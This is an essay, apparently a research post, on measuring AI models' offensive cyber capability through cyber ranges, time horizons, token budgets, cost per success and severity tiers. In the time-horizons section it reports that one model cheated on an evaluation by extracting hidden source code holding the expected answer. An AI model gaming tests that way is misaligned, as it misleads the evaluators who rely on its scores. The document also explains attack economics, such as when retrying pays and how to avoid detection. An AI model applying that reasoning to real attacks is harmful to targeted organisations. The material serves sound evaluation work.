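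A task counted as solvable only if a model solved it in at least two attempts, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. The rule is sensible for tracking general progress, but it also excludes rare successes. A model with a 10% success rate on a task would solve it at least twice in five attempts only 8% of the time.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's cyber ranges show this in complete attacks. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders and contains an attack route planted by AISI. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete the attack.

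*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reported the early results. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the mean number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024 version) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). No attempt reached the end, and the best completed 22 steps.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and a failure ended the attempt, a mean of 9.8 completed steps would correspond to a success rate of about 91% per step and a 5% chance of completing the range. A rate of just over 98% per step would raise that chance to 60%. The real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small improvement at each step can make complete attacks common.

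In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The first version AISI tested succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report from the cryptocurrency site Yellow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports six successes in ten attempts for a later version of the same model and three in ten for GPT-5.5.

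With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. The 95% intervals run from 7% to 65% for three successes and from 26% to 88% for six. But the token budget clearly mattered. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and no model completed the range with a limit below 30 million.

The later version of Mythos Preview also produced the three completions of Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI notes that the improvement came without a new model release, so a test of one version may be out of date when the developer ships the next.

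On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. It followed many standard defensive practices and did not plant a way in. The model starts without login credentials and has to take over the research department's Windows systems by recovering an encoded form of the administrator's password.

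GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. The improvement over Sol is far too large to be luck, but the newer models may not be perfectly reliable, because twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at one-sided 95% confidence.

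GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but a tighter token budget could have hidden this completely. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of the attempts would have failed under the 50-million-token limit of AISI's earlier study. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest attempt cost about $50 and the median one $168. If the price per token was about the same in both, the fastest attempt used roughly 22 million tokens, and a 10-million-token limit would probably have reduced the model's score to zero.

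The same reasoning applies to Sol's failures. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's remark that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that apply to public users. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well inside the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or ordinary users, which removed some obstacles but also some ways in.

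The most serious problem was a misconfigured router. It let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. Skipping that first step can change the result a great deal. If a model could break in from outside only 10% of the time, it would complete the whole attack in at most 10% of attempts, however good it was at the rest. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

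These caveats make the result weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, but they don't explain the gap between the models, since Sol had the same advantages. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the Astra models can do.

### Time horizons at different reliabilities

Cyber ranges are expensive to build, and each is a single task. Time horizons are a more general way to describe long tasks. METR, a research nonprofit, times human experts on a set of software tasks and has each model attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from how long a task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually works several times faster than the human.

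METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a logistic curve, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(s × log₂(t/h))),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and s is how steeply the odds of success fall with each doubling of t. The table shows what follows from an illustrative slope of 0.6.

| Success rate | Horizon as a multiple of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
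|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1/202 | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 1/5 | 2 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 10% | 12.7 | 127 hours |
| 1% | 202 | about 2,000 hours |

The same model can therefore have a horizon of three minutes or a year of full-time work, depending on the required reliability. The upper rows matter for a company that wants to delegate work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only with a success rate of 98% or more. The bottom row is more relevant to an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, because he has a 63% chance of at least one success when p is 1%.

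The bottom row is also the least trustworthy. With a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the 1% horizon would be about 580 times the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.8 it would be only 54 times. Over the same range, the 80% horizon moves only from about a seventh of the 50% horizon to a third. There are also almost no long tasks to check the curve against. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were meant to take a human 16 hours or more. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

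The success rate at a given length is also an average over tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. A predicted success rate of 1% could mean that one very long task in a hundred is easy for the model and the other 99 are impossible, in which case retrying would not help an attacker who needed to complete one of the 99.

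*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique posted online, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because its curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. Unusually hard tasks lower the 80% horizon more than unusually easy ones raise it. At low success rates the effect should reverse, because a few unusually easy long tasks are enough to produce a 1% success rate. If the critique is right, METR's curve may understate the horizon for rare successes.

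The token budget also affects horizons. In estimating horizons for cyber tasks, AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to allow comparison with older models. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million lengthened the 80% horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. Horizons also grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

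The 14-hour figure should be treated with some caution because AISI earlier described the longest task in its cyber suite as taking an expert about 12 hours. Still, individual results show the same trend. Under the lower limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt but sometimes failed the sixth. AISI found that without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too.

A fixed token budget distorts horizons because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked for the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found that this number grew roughly in proportion to the time a human needs. Tasks that take a human a minute needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and week-long tasks needed billions. Any fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers measured success rates on the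 tasks needed to estimate a 1% horizon.

Cheating is another large source of uncertainty. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to The Decoder, Sol's time horizon was either 11 hours or far more than 16 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

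Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20), that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks to its suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have reached a time horizon of about one working week, and that frontier horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

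On the illustrative curve, four doublings raise the success rate on a given task from 1% to 10%. At the current pace, that would take a little over 14 months. This rough estimate suggests that rare successes could become ten times as common without a break in the trend.

### Limits on turns, time or tokens

Evaluators limit attempts by turns, time or tokens, and the choice affects which model looks better. McFadyen and colleagues converted the usual limits into tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns came to about 16 million tokens, and on TerminalBench, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million.

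Sixteen million tokens for 250 turns may seem like a lot, but these totals count everything the model reads as well as what it writes. At each turn, the model normally rereads the whole record of the attempt. If every turn adds 500 tokens, the record is only 125,000 tokens long after 250 turns, yet the model has processed

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 250) ≈ 15.7 million tokens.

Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the number of tokens, until the software starts to summarize the record. A "tenfold larger budget" can therefore be a very different increase depending on whether the budget is measured in turns or tokens.

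A limit on turns is easy to understand and doesn't depend on hardware speed. But it favors models that pack a lot of reasoning or several commands into each response over models that work in small steps.

Time limits favor fast models, and results can change when a provider's servers are busy or a program takes a long time to run. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median success took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A 24-hour limit would have cut off at least half of the older model's successful attempts but kept at least half of the newer one's, creating a gap in success rates when there was none in the actual test. A time limit still makes sense when the attacker has a deadline, for example if the flaw will be fixed within a day.

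Token limits are the closest of the three to the amount of computing a model uses. They also let evaluators plot the whole curve of success rate against budget from one set of long attempts, by recording how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. The score for any smaller budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded within it. However, a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, so equal token limits don't mean equal costs. A spending limit would allow a fairer comparison from the attacker's point of view.

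Whatever unit the budget is measured in, McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the curve of scores across budgets instead of a single score, and comparing old and new models over the same wide range. Readers can then find the points on the curve that match a well-funded attacker and a novice. They also recommend stating whether the model could submit more than one answer and whether it learned which were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received this feedback and 9.3 when it didn't.

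### Agents that stop before the limit

A generous limit makes little difference if the model gives up first. In many sections of AISI's main experiment, models gave up more often than they ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, only 0.3% of attempts with feedback ran out of tokens, while 31% ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. TerminalBench was the main exception, where about a third of attempts without feedback ran out.

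*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) studied early stopping on ExploitBench, which divides the exploitation of 41 browser flaws into 16 abilities. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, were given up to 2,000 turns per attempt. DeepSeek stopped before the limit in 96.7% of attempts and MiMo in 92.7%. A published score "at 2,000 turns" would therefore mostly have described what the models did before stopping early.

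When the researchers extended the attempts, the mean number of abilities rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo. The benefit faded quickly. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 abilities between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, by which point it was trying to stop in 42% of its turns.

The effect was larger on the 21 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had fully exploited. MiMo's coverage, which counts every ability it showed in at least one of three attempts, rose from 32.4% when it could stop freely to 67.0% with the most effective form of continuation. GPT-5.5 had reached 58.6% on the same flaws, but it had only 300 turns, so the comparison favors MiMo. Even so, an evaluator who ended each run when MiMo first stopped would have greatly overestimated the gap between the two models' abilities.

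The models' explanations for stopping were also unreliable. They often declared that some ability was impossible to achieve on a given flaw. When they continued anyway, DeepSeek achieved the "impossible" ability 10.6% of the time and MiMo 13.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up for a similar reason on ExploitGym, so its low score there may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill.

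## The cost of one success and the limits on retrying

An attacker can spend money on longer attempts or on more of them. Cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded, makes the two options comparable. Irregular, the testing company that studied large budgets with AISI, proposed the measure in December 2025. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that if an attempt costs $1 and 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker can expect to pay $100 for a success, even though a 1% success rate sounds like a lack of ability.

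### From a success rate to a price

Since a success takes 1/p independent attempts on average, its expected cost is c/p, where c is the average cost of an attempt.

An attacker who spends the average cost of one success may still fail. When p, the chance of success per attempt, is small, 1/p attempts give only about a 63% chance of at least one success. By the rule of three, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, which cost about three times as much.

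Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. The last column adds the sum needed for a 95% chance.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average attempt | Average successful attempt | Cost per success | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 | about $670 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 | about $2,900 |

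The model succeeds more than twice as often on the network challenge as on the encryption challenge, but a success on the network challenge costs four times as much. This is partly because Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per attempt on the network challenge and only 100 on the encryption challenge.

Failed attempts account for nearly all the cost. On the network challenge, a successful attempt costs about $7, but there are on average 23 failed attempts for each success, at about $42 each. Failures are more expensive because they tend to run until they hit the limit, while a successful attempt stops when it reaches the goal.

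The cost per success therefore depends on when the evaluator ends an attempt. If Irregular had stopped every attempt on the network challenge at $10 without losing any successes, each success would have cost at most about $240. AISI found that on difficult tasks, cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget for each attempt grows. Very short attempts hardly ever succeed, while the extra spending on very long attempts goes mostly to ones that have already gone wrong.

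For example, a model might succeed in 1% of attempts with a $2 limit, 10% with a $10 limit and 12% with a $40 limit. If attempts usually run to the limit, a success costs about $200, $100 and $333 respectively. The $40 limit gives the highest success rate, but an attacker who can retry would choose the $10 limit. AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several limits and finding the lowest.

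In the Firefox experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 to get two exploits, or about $2,000 each. This estimate is uncertain because two successes would be unsurprising if the true average were anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per experiment. The 95% interval for the cost of one exploit therefore runs from about $550 to $16,500.

### The $50 flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview on its source code about a thousand times, at a total cost of just under $20,000. They told each copy of the model to focus on a different file so that the copies would not keep finding the same flaw. The most serious discovery was a 27-year-old mistake in how OpenBSD handles network connections, which would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts them.

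The attempt that found this flaw in a famously secure system cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which attempt would succeed. A person with $50 could have paid for two or three average attempts out of the thousand, with roughly a 1 in 400 chance of including the successful one.

The better figure depends on what counts as a success. For a flaw as serious as this one, it is just under $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, and if any of those counts as a success, the cost is probably closer to $500. Neither figure is a reliable forecast for the next search, because this one found only one flaw that serious, and OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

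Better guesses about where to look would lower the cost toward $50. Carlini and colleagues already did some of this by having the model rate each file from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then starting with the highest-rated files.

The same confusion can arise when comparing models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at equal prices per token. That comparison excludes failed runs, but here the full cost per success probably fell too, because Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest test suite, compared with 34 for Sol.

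### When retrying pays

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved if a slim chance of success translates into a manageable cost. That is right for an attacker who can keep paying until an attempt works, which requires four conditions:

1. Failed attempts are cheap.
2. They do not alert the target's owner or lead to stronger defenses.
3. The attacker can recognize a success.
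4. The same obstacle does not block every attempt.

The OpenBSD search met all of these conditions. An attempt cost less than $20 on average. The model worked on its own copy of the software, cut off from the internet, so OpenBSD's developers could not have noticed the failures. Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues looked for involve misuse of memory, which a standard tool detects almost perfectly. When they sent Mozilla 112 such bugs in Firefox, all of them turned out to be real. An agent that found nothing in one file did not stop another from finding something elsewhere.

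Whether $20 or $2,000 is cheap depends on what a success is worth. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested this on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency without human involvement. In a simulation, they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, at an average of $1.22 per attempt. The model found two exploitable flaws, a success rate of 0.07%, at a cost of $1,738 each. The exploits would have earned an average of $1,847, for a profit of $109 each. The attack was profitable even though its success rate would round to zero on most benchmarks, but a 7% rise in costs would have made it a loss.

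Laboratory trials are harder to repeat than attempts at a software exploit, a hundred of which can run in parallel overnight. A trial with living organisms uses up materials and skilled labor, and the organisms need time to grow. If each trial took two weeks and 1% succeeded, it would take nearly four years on average to get one success by running trials one after another.

**Recognizing a success.** Xiao and colleagues could easily check whether an attack had worked, by testing whether the attacker's balance had risen by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. Logic flaws are harder to check. A program doesn't crash when its login page lets in someone it shouldn't, and Carlini and colleagues say they lose their almost perfect way of checking findings of this kind. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, paying someone v to inspect every result raises the cost per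 success from c/p to (c + v)/p. With $1 attempts, a 1% success rate and $100 for an hour of an expert's time on each result, the cost per success rises from $100 to $10,100.

Failed experiments in biology can also be hard to learn from. For a test in its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI had scientists write up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, introduce realistic mistakes and describe the failed results. Twelve other experts with PhDs then tried to diagnose the failures. The 80th-percentile score was only 36.4%, so even a good specialist often learns little from a failed experiment. AI may be making this easier, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Better advice can raise the success rate of each trial, but the cultures still take as long to grow.

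### Failures that raise the alarm

Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the attack, because the owner notices and blocks the attacker or fixes the flaw. The chance S of ever succeeding satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, since the attacker either succeeds at once or fails, escapes notice and starts again. Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Eventual success if p = 1% | Eventual success if p = 10% |
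|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |

If failures have no consequences, raising the per-attempt success rate from 1% to 10% only lowers the cost per success. If half of all failures end the attack, the same rise makes eventual success about nine times as likely. Against a well-guarded target, the per-attempt success rate is therefore close to the right measure, and cost per success is much less informative.

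In testing GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported pass@12 on capture-the-flag tasks but pass@1 on CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. It used pass@1 there partly because an attacker who succeeds consistently is more likely to evade systems that look for repeated attempts.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured how an active defender affects an attacker's success. Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour to collect hidden flags from simulated networks. Without a defender, it collected all six on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. When a second AI agent with control of every machine defended the network, Claude collected none on either. With a defender on only one machine of the larger network, Claude still collected 18 to 21 flags.

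The full defense was partly unrealistic, because on the larger network the defenders made every server unreachable, which few companies could do. Much of the effect also came from hardening in the first few minutes, so the defense was not mainly a response to failed attempts.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 contests between an attacking agent and a defending one. The defender noticed the attack in 17 of them, after between eight minutes and more than two hours, usually because of network scans and failed logins, which repeated attempts produce. In the other three, it never noticed. When AISI let AI agents attack a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product did not flag anything they did.

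Real attackers can also avoid the problem by moving on to another target, since an alarm at one company does little to protect the next. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) describes an attacker with limited skills who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks.

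Besides the target's owner, the provider of a commercial AI service may notice an attack, and repeated attempts through the service give it more chances to do so. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group against about 30 organizations, with a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private hardware doesn't risk detection by a provider.

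### When every attempt meets the same obstacle

In all 20 of Balassone and colleagues' contests, the attacker was Opus 4.6, imitating one of five known hacking groups. It broke into a simulated company network in all ten attempts, but its ten attempts on a simulated military network all ended in a successful defense or a stalemate.

The average success rate is 50%, so four attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success if they were independent. Retrying achieved almost nothing on the military network, where one attempt included more than 80,000 password guesses. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout decided the outcome, because its isolated segments stopped the attacker at the edge.

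Two networks are too few to establish the cause, and these two differed in other ways. In an earlier study, an attacker with no opponent did overcome the obstacle and take over the whole military network, but it needed about 48 hours in total, compared with five and a half hours per attempt here.

Mythos Preview met a similar limit in the Linux kernel. In several thousand scans, it found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but the kernel's layers of defense kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. It did build nearly a dozen exploits that give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. The same defenses might have stopped a thousand more attempts at the remote attack.

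The average cost per success doesn't show how successes are distributed across targets. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and the average success rate is 1%, so a success costs $1,000 on average. The rate could be 1% because each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every target, or because attempts always succeed on one target in 100 and never on the rest. The table shows the chance of at least one success for $1,000, which buys 100 attempts.

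| How the attacker uses 100 attempts | Every target falls 1% of the time | One target in 100 always falls |
|---|---|---|
| All on one randomly chosen target | 63% | 1% |
| One on each of 100 randomly chosen targets | 63% | 63% |

If one target in 100 always falls and the rest never do, the attacker learns everything from the first attempt at a target, and another 99 attempts at it are wasted. Spreading the attempts over many targets works equally well in both cases. So $1,000 is a fair estimate of the cost of breaking into *some* target, but success against a particular target costs $10 if that target is vulnerable and is impossible at any price if it isn't.

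The smart-contract search looks more like the case in which attempts on a few targets always succeed. Xiao and colleagues ran a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same 2,849 contracts. It too found two flaws, worth the same $3,694 in total, so the two models almost certainly found the same ones. If success had been equally likely on every contract, the models would have been extremely unlikely to find the same two flaws.

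Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by attempting the same target repeatedly. After one success, further attempts at that target will always succeed if the target always falls, but will succeed only 1% of the time if all targets are equally hard. Running each target once gives the right average price but doesn't show which case applies.

### Prices, skills and unsolved tasks

Costs in dollars go out of date quickly. Irregular suggests that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and recommends repeating tests regularly or also reporting the number of tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens also falls. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number needed for a successful smart-contract exploit fell by 70.2%, so the same computing budget could produce about 3.4 times as many exploits. If a new model succeeded as often as its predecessor at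 a hundredth of the price, its benchmark score would be the same, but a $100,000 attack would cost $1,000.

The cost of one success also depends on the attacker. A skilled group may build better supporting software than the evaluator has, while a novice may be unable to get the evaluator's setup to work. For its tests of real systems, Irregular reports the success rate with whichever supporting software performed best. That rate is suitable for assessing capable attackers but overstates what a novice would achieve. Irregular recommends a safety margin to account for attackers who find cheaper methods.

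Like benchmark scores, an average cost per success over several tasks can hide rare successes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives Irregular's average cost per success as $10.80 for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, $3.70 for network attacks and $12.90 for evading detection. These averages include only the challenges the model solved, so an average like this can rise because a model has improved. If an old model solves nine tasks at $10 each, and a new one solves the same nine at $5 each and a tenth at $500, the average rises from $10 to $54.50.

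This makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success, a clear improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol was slightly more capable than GPT-5.5, but its successes cost about the same or slightly more. Only a task-by-task comparison could show whether Sol was less efficient or had added some expensive successes.

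If a model has never solved a task, its cost per success can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 means much more than failure after $2. If n attempts at c dollars each all failed, the rule of three puts the probability of success per attempt, p, at no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The cost per success, c/p, is then at least about nc/3, or a third of the total spent. An attacker using the same methods should therefore expect to pay at least about $3,300 per success if the evaluators spent $10,000 without one, but the bound is only about 67 cents if they spent $2.

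Irregular also suggests that a task with no successes probably marks a real limit on the model's ability. That inference is reasonable after $10,000 of failed attempts, but not after $2. Even the $3,300 bound depends on the attempts being independent and the attacker having no better tools than the evaluator. If the same obstacle stopped every attempt, one new idea for getting past it could reduce the cost of the next success to that of an ordinary run.

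## Scoring results by severity

Cost per success, like every other measure so far, depends on what counts as a success. In software security, evaluators often count any crash, but a crash alone lets an attacker do little more than interrupt a service. If he can also run his own code on the machine, he can read its files, copy its passwords and move on to other machines. If a crash and a takeover each earn one point, a model that learns to turn its crashes into takeovers will get the same score as before.

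Severity tiers rank outcomes by how much harm they would allow. Evaluators report how many attempts reached each tier, which makes a jump in rare successes visible.

### Ten takeovers in 7,000 attempts

Carlini and colleagues describe a test that Anthropic regularly runs on about a thousand open-source projects. The model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where these programs take in outside data. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each attempt on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is complete control over what the program does next.

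| Worst outcome | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 (at tier 3) | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

If any crash counted as a success, the score would rise from about 4% to about 9%. Readers would see a clear improvement, but not that the newer model had started taking over programs. The ten takeovers are 0.14% of the attempts, which rounds to zero. Partial credit would not reveal them either, because if each attempt earned zero to five points according to its tier, the ten takeovers would add only 0.007 points to the average.

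Ten takeovers are enough to rule out luck as the main explanation. If the two models were equally good at takeovers, all ten would come from Mythos Preview only about once in a thousand comparisons. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because by the rule of three, Opus 4.6's true rate could be as high as 0.04%, or about three takeovers in 7,000 attempts.

The ten targets were separate, fully patched programs, so an attacker could have used any of these takeovers against up-to-date software. Because the test made only one attempt per entry point, it can't show how many more programs would have been taken over with repeated attempts.

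### The ExploitBench ladder

Anthropic's scale has few steps between an ordinary crash and a takeover. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses a finer scale that groups the benchmark's 16 abilities, called flags, into five tiers. Google has offered $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of the 41 bugs against a version of V8 in use.

Each model receives V8's source code, a short description of the bug and the change that fixed it, but no example of an attack. V8's defenses stay on, including a sandbox around the memory that stores a web page's objects. Each model gets three runs per bug, of up to 300 turns each, and gets credit for a flag if it earns it in any of the three.

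The table gives the number of bugs on which three of the models reached each stage. The last two rows together form the top tier.

| What the model achieved | Flags | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 3 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Some control of memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Some access to memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
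| Redirected the program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Ran its own code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

If models only had to trigger the bug to pass, the three would score 59%, 66% and 90%, with Mythos Preview's score a little over a third higher than GPT-5.5's. If they had to execute code, Mythos Preview would score 44% and the other two 0%. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs, typically in two of its three runs, so most of these were not lucky single successes.

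GPT-5.5's result of zero depends partly on the supporting software. When Lee and Brumley replaced their own software with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-5.5 exploited one bug to run its own code, at a cost of $17.80.

The grading uses no language model. To check whether an input triggers the bug, the grader runs it on both the flawed and repaired versions of V8 and compares the results. To check whether the model can read memory, the grader hides a random number that the model's program must return. For code execution, the program must perform an action that ordinary JavaScript can't, using a new random string each time.

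The grader runs every submission three times with memory arranged differently each time, and it counts a flag only if it appears in all three runs. This rule excluded 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address. It also gives no credit to an exploit that works two times out of three, though many attackers would find such an exploit useful.

### Where models get stuck

Dividing each row of the table by the one above gives the conditional success rate, the share of bugs at one stage that also reached the next. This assumes that every bug counted at a later stage was also counted at the earlier ones. The table treats redirecting the program and running code as one step.

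| Step | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| From reaching the code to triggering the bug | 59% | 66% | 90% |
| From triggering to control inside the sandbox | 50% | 48% | 95% |
| From inside the sandbox to outside | 0% | 15% | 60% |
| From outside the sandbox to running code | no cases | 0% | 86% |

Multiplying the rates in a column gives the overall success rate. For Mythos Preview, 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.86 is about 44%, or 18 bugs out of 41.

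The sandbox is the main barrier for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The samples for these two models are small, and Opus 4.7's zero out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. But the same pattern holds across all eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested, which together gained some control inside the sandbox in 54 cases and got outside it in two.

Lee and Brumley write that once Mythos Preview had some control inside the sandbox, its chance of getting out was "essentially 1". By their counts, it got out on 21 of 35 bugs, or 60%. The higher figure applies only to those 21 bugs, where it is true by definition. Getting out of the sandbox was the hardest step for Mythos Preview too.

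Conditional rates can also overstate the ability of weaker models. The public models made most of their progress on one relatively easy class of bugs, so the bugs they took as far as the sandbox were probably easier on average than the 35 that Mythos Preview took that far. On the same bugs, the gap between 15% and 60% might well be wider.

Lee and Brumley think the barrier does not just reflect a lack of turns, because failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. That is weak evidence, since a model that stops early never reaches the limit. A second set of runs, in which the software prompted models to keep going and to submit whatever they had, is more informative. In those runs, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but it got outside on only one instead of two.

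This result supports a common objection to partial credit, that progress on the early steps may not predict success on the later ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is another example. It gained some control inside the sandbox on 16 bugs, more than any other public model, but never escaped it. A safety team that saw only these numbers could have concluded that Gemini was closest to a working exploit, even though GPT-5.5 had already come within one flag of one.

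The objection is weaker for forecasts across generations of models. In Anthropic's Firefox test, frequent partial progress came before frequent full exploits. Lee and Brumley also expected public models to close the gap with Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, and GPT-6 Astra did so within four months. So a ladder can show which step is holding models back, but not when they will get past it. A rise in success at that step deserves more attention than an equal rise at a lower one.

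### A near tie on expert tasks

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute that seem to conflict with ExploitBench. The institute has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

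Two models could tie on one test and get 0 and 18 exploits on another for several reasons. The advanced tasks cover a range of skills, including breaking encryption, unpacking disguised malware and writing exploits, and GPT-5.5 may be better at some of these and worse at others. ExploitBench tests only exploit development, against one unusually well-defended program.

The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, not six, so the institute may also have tested the earlier, weaker version.

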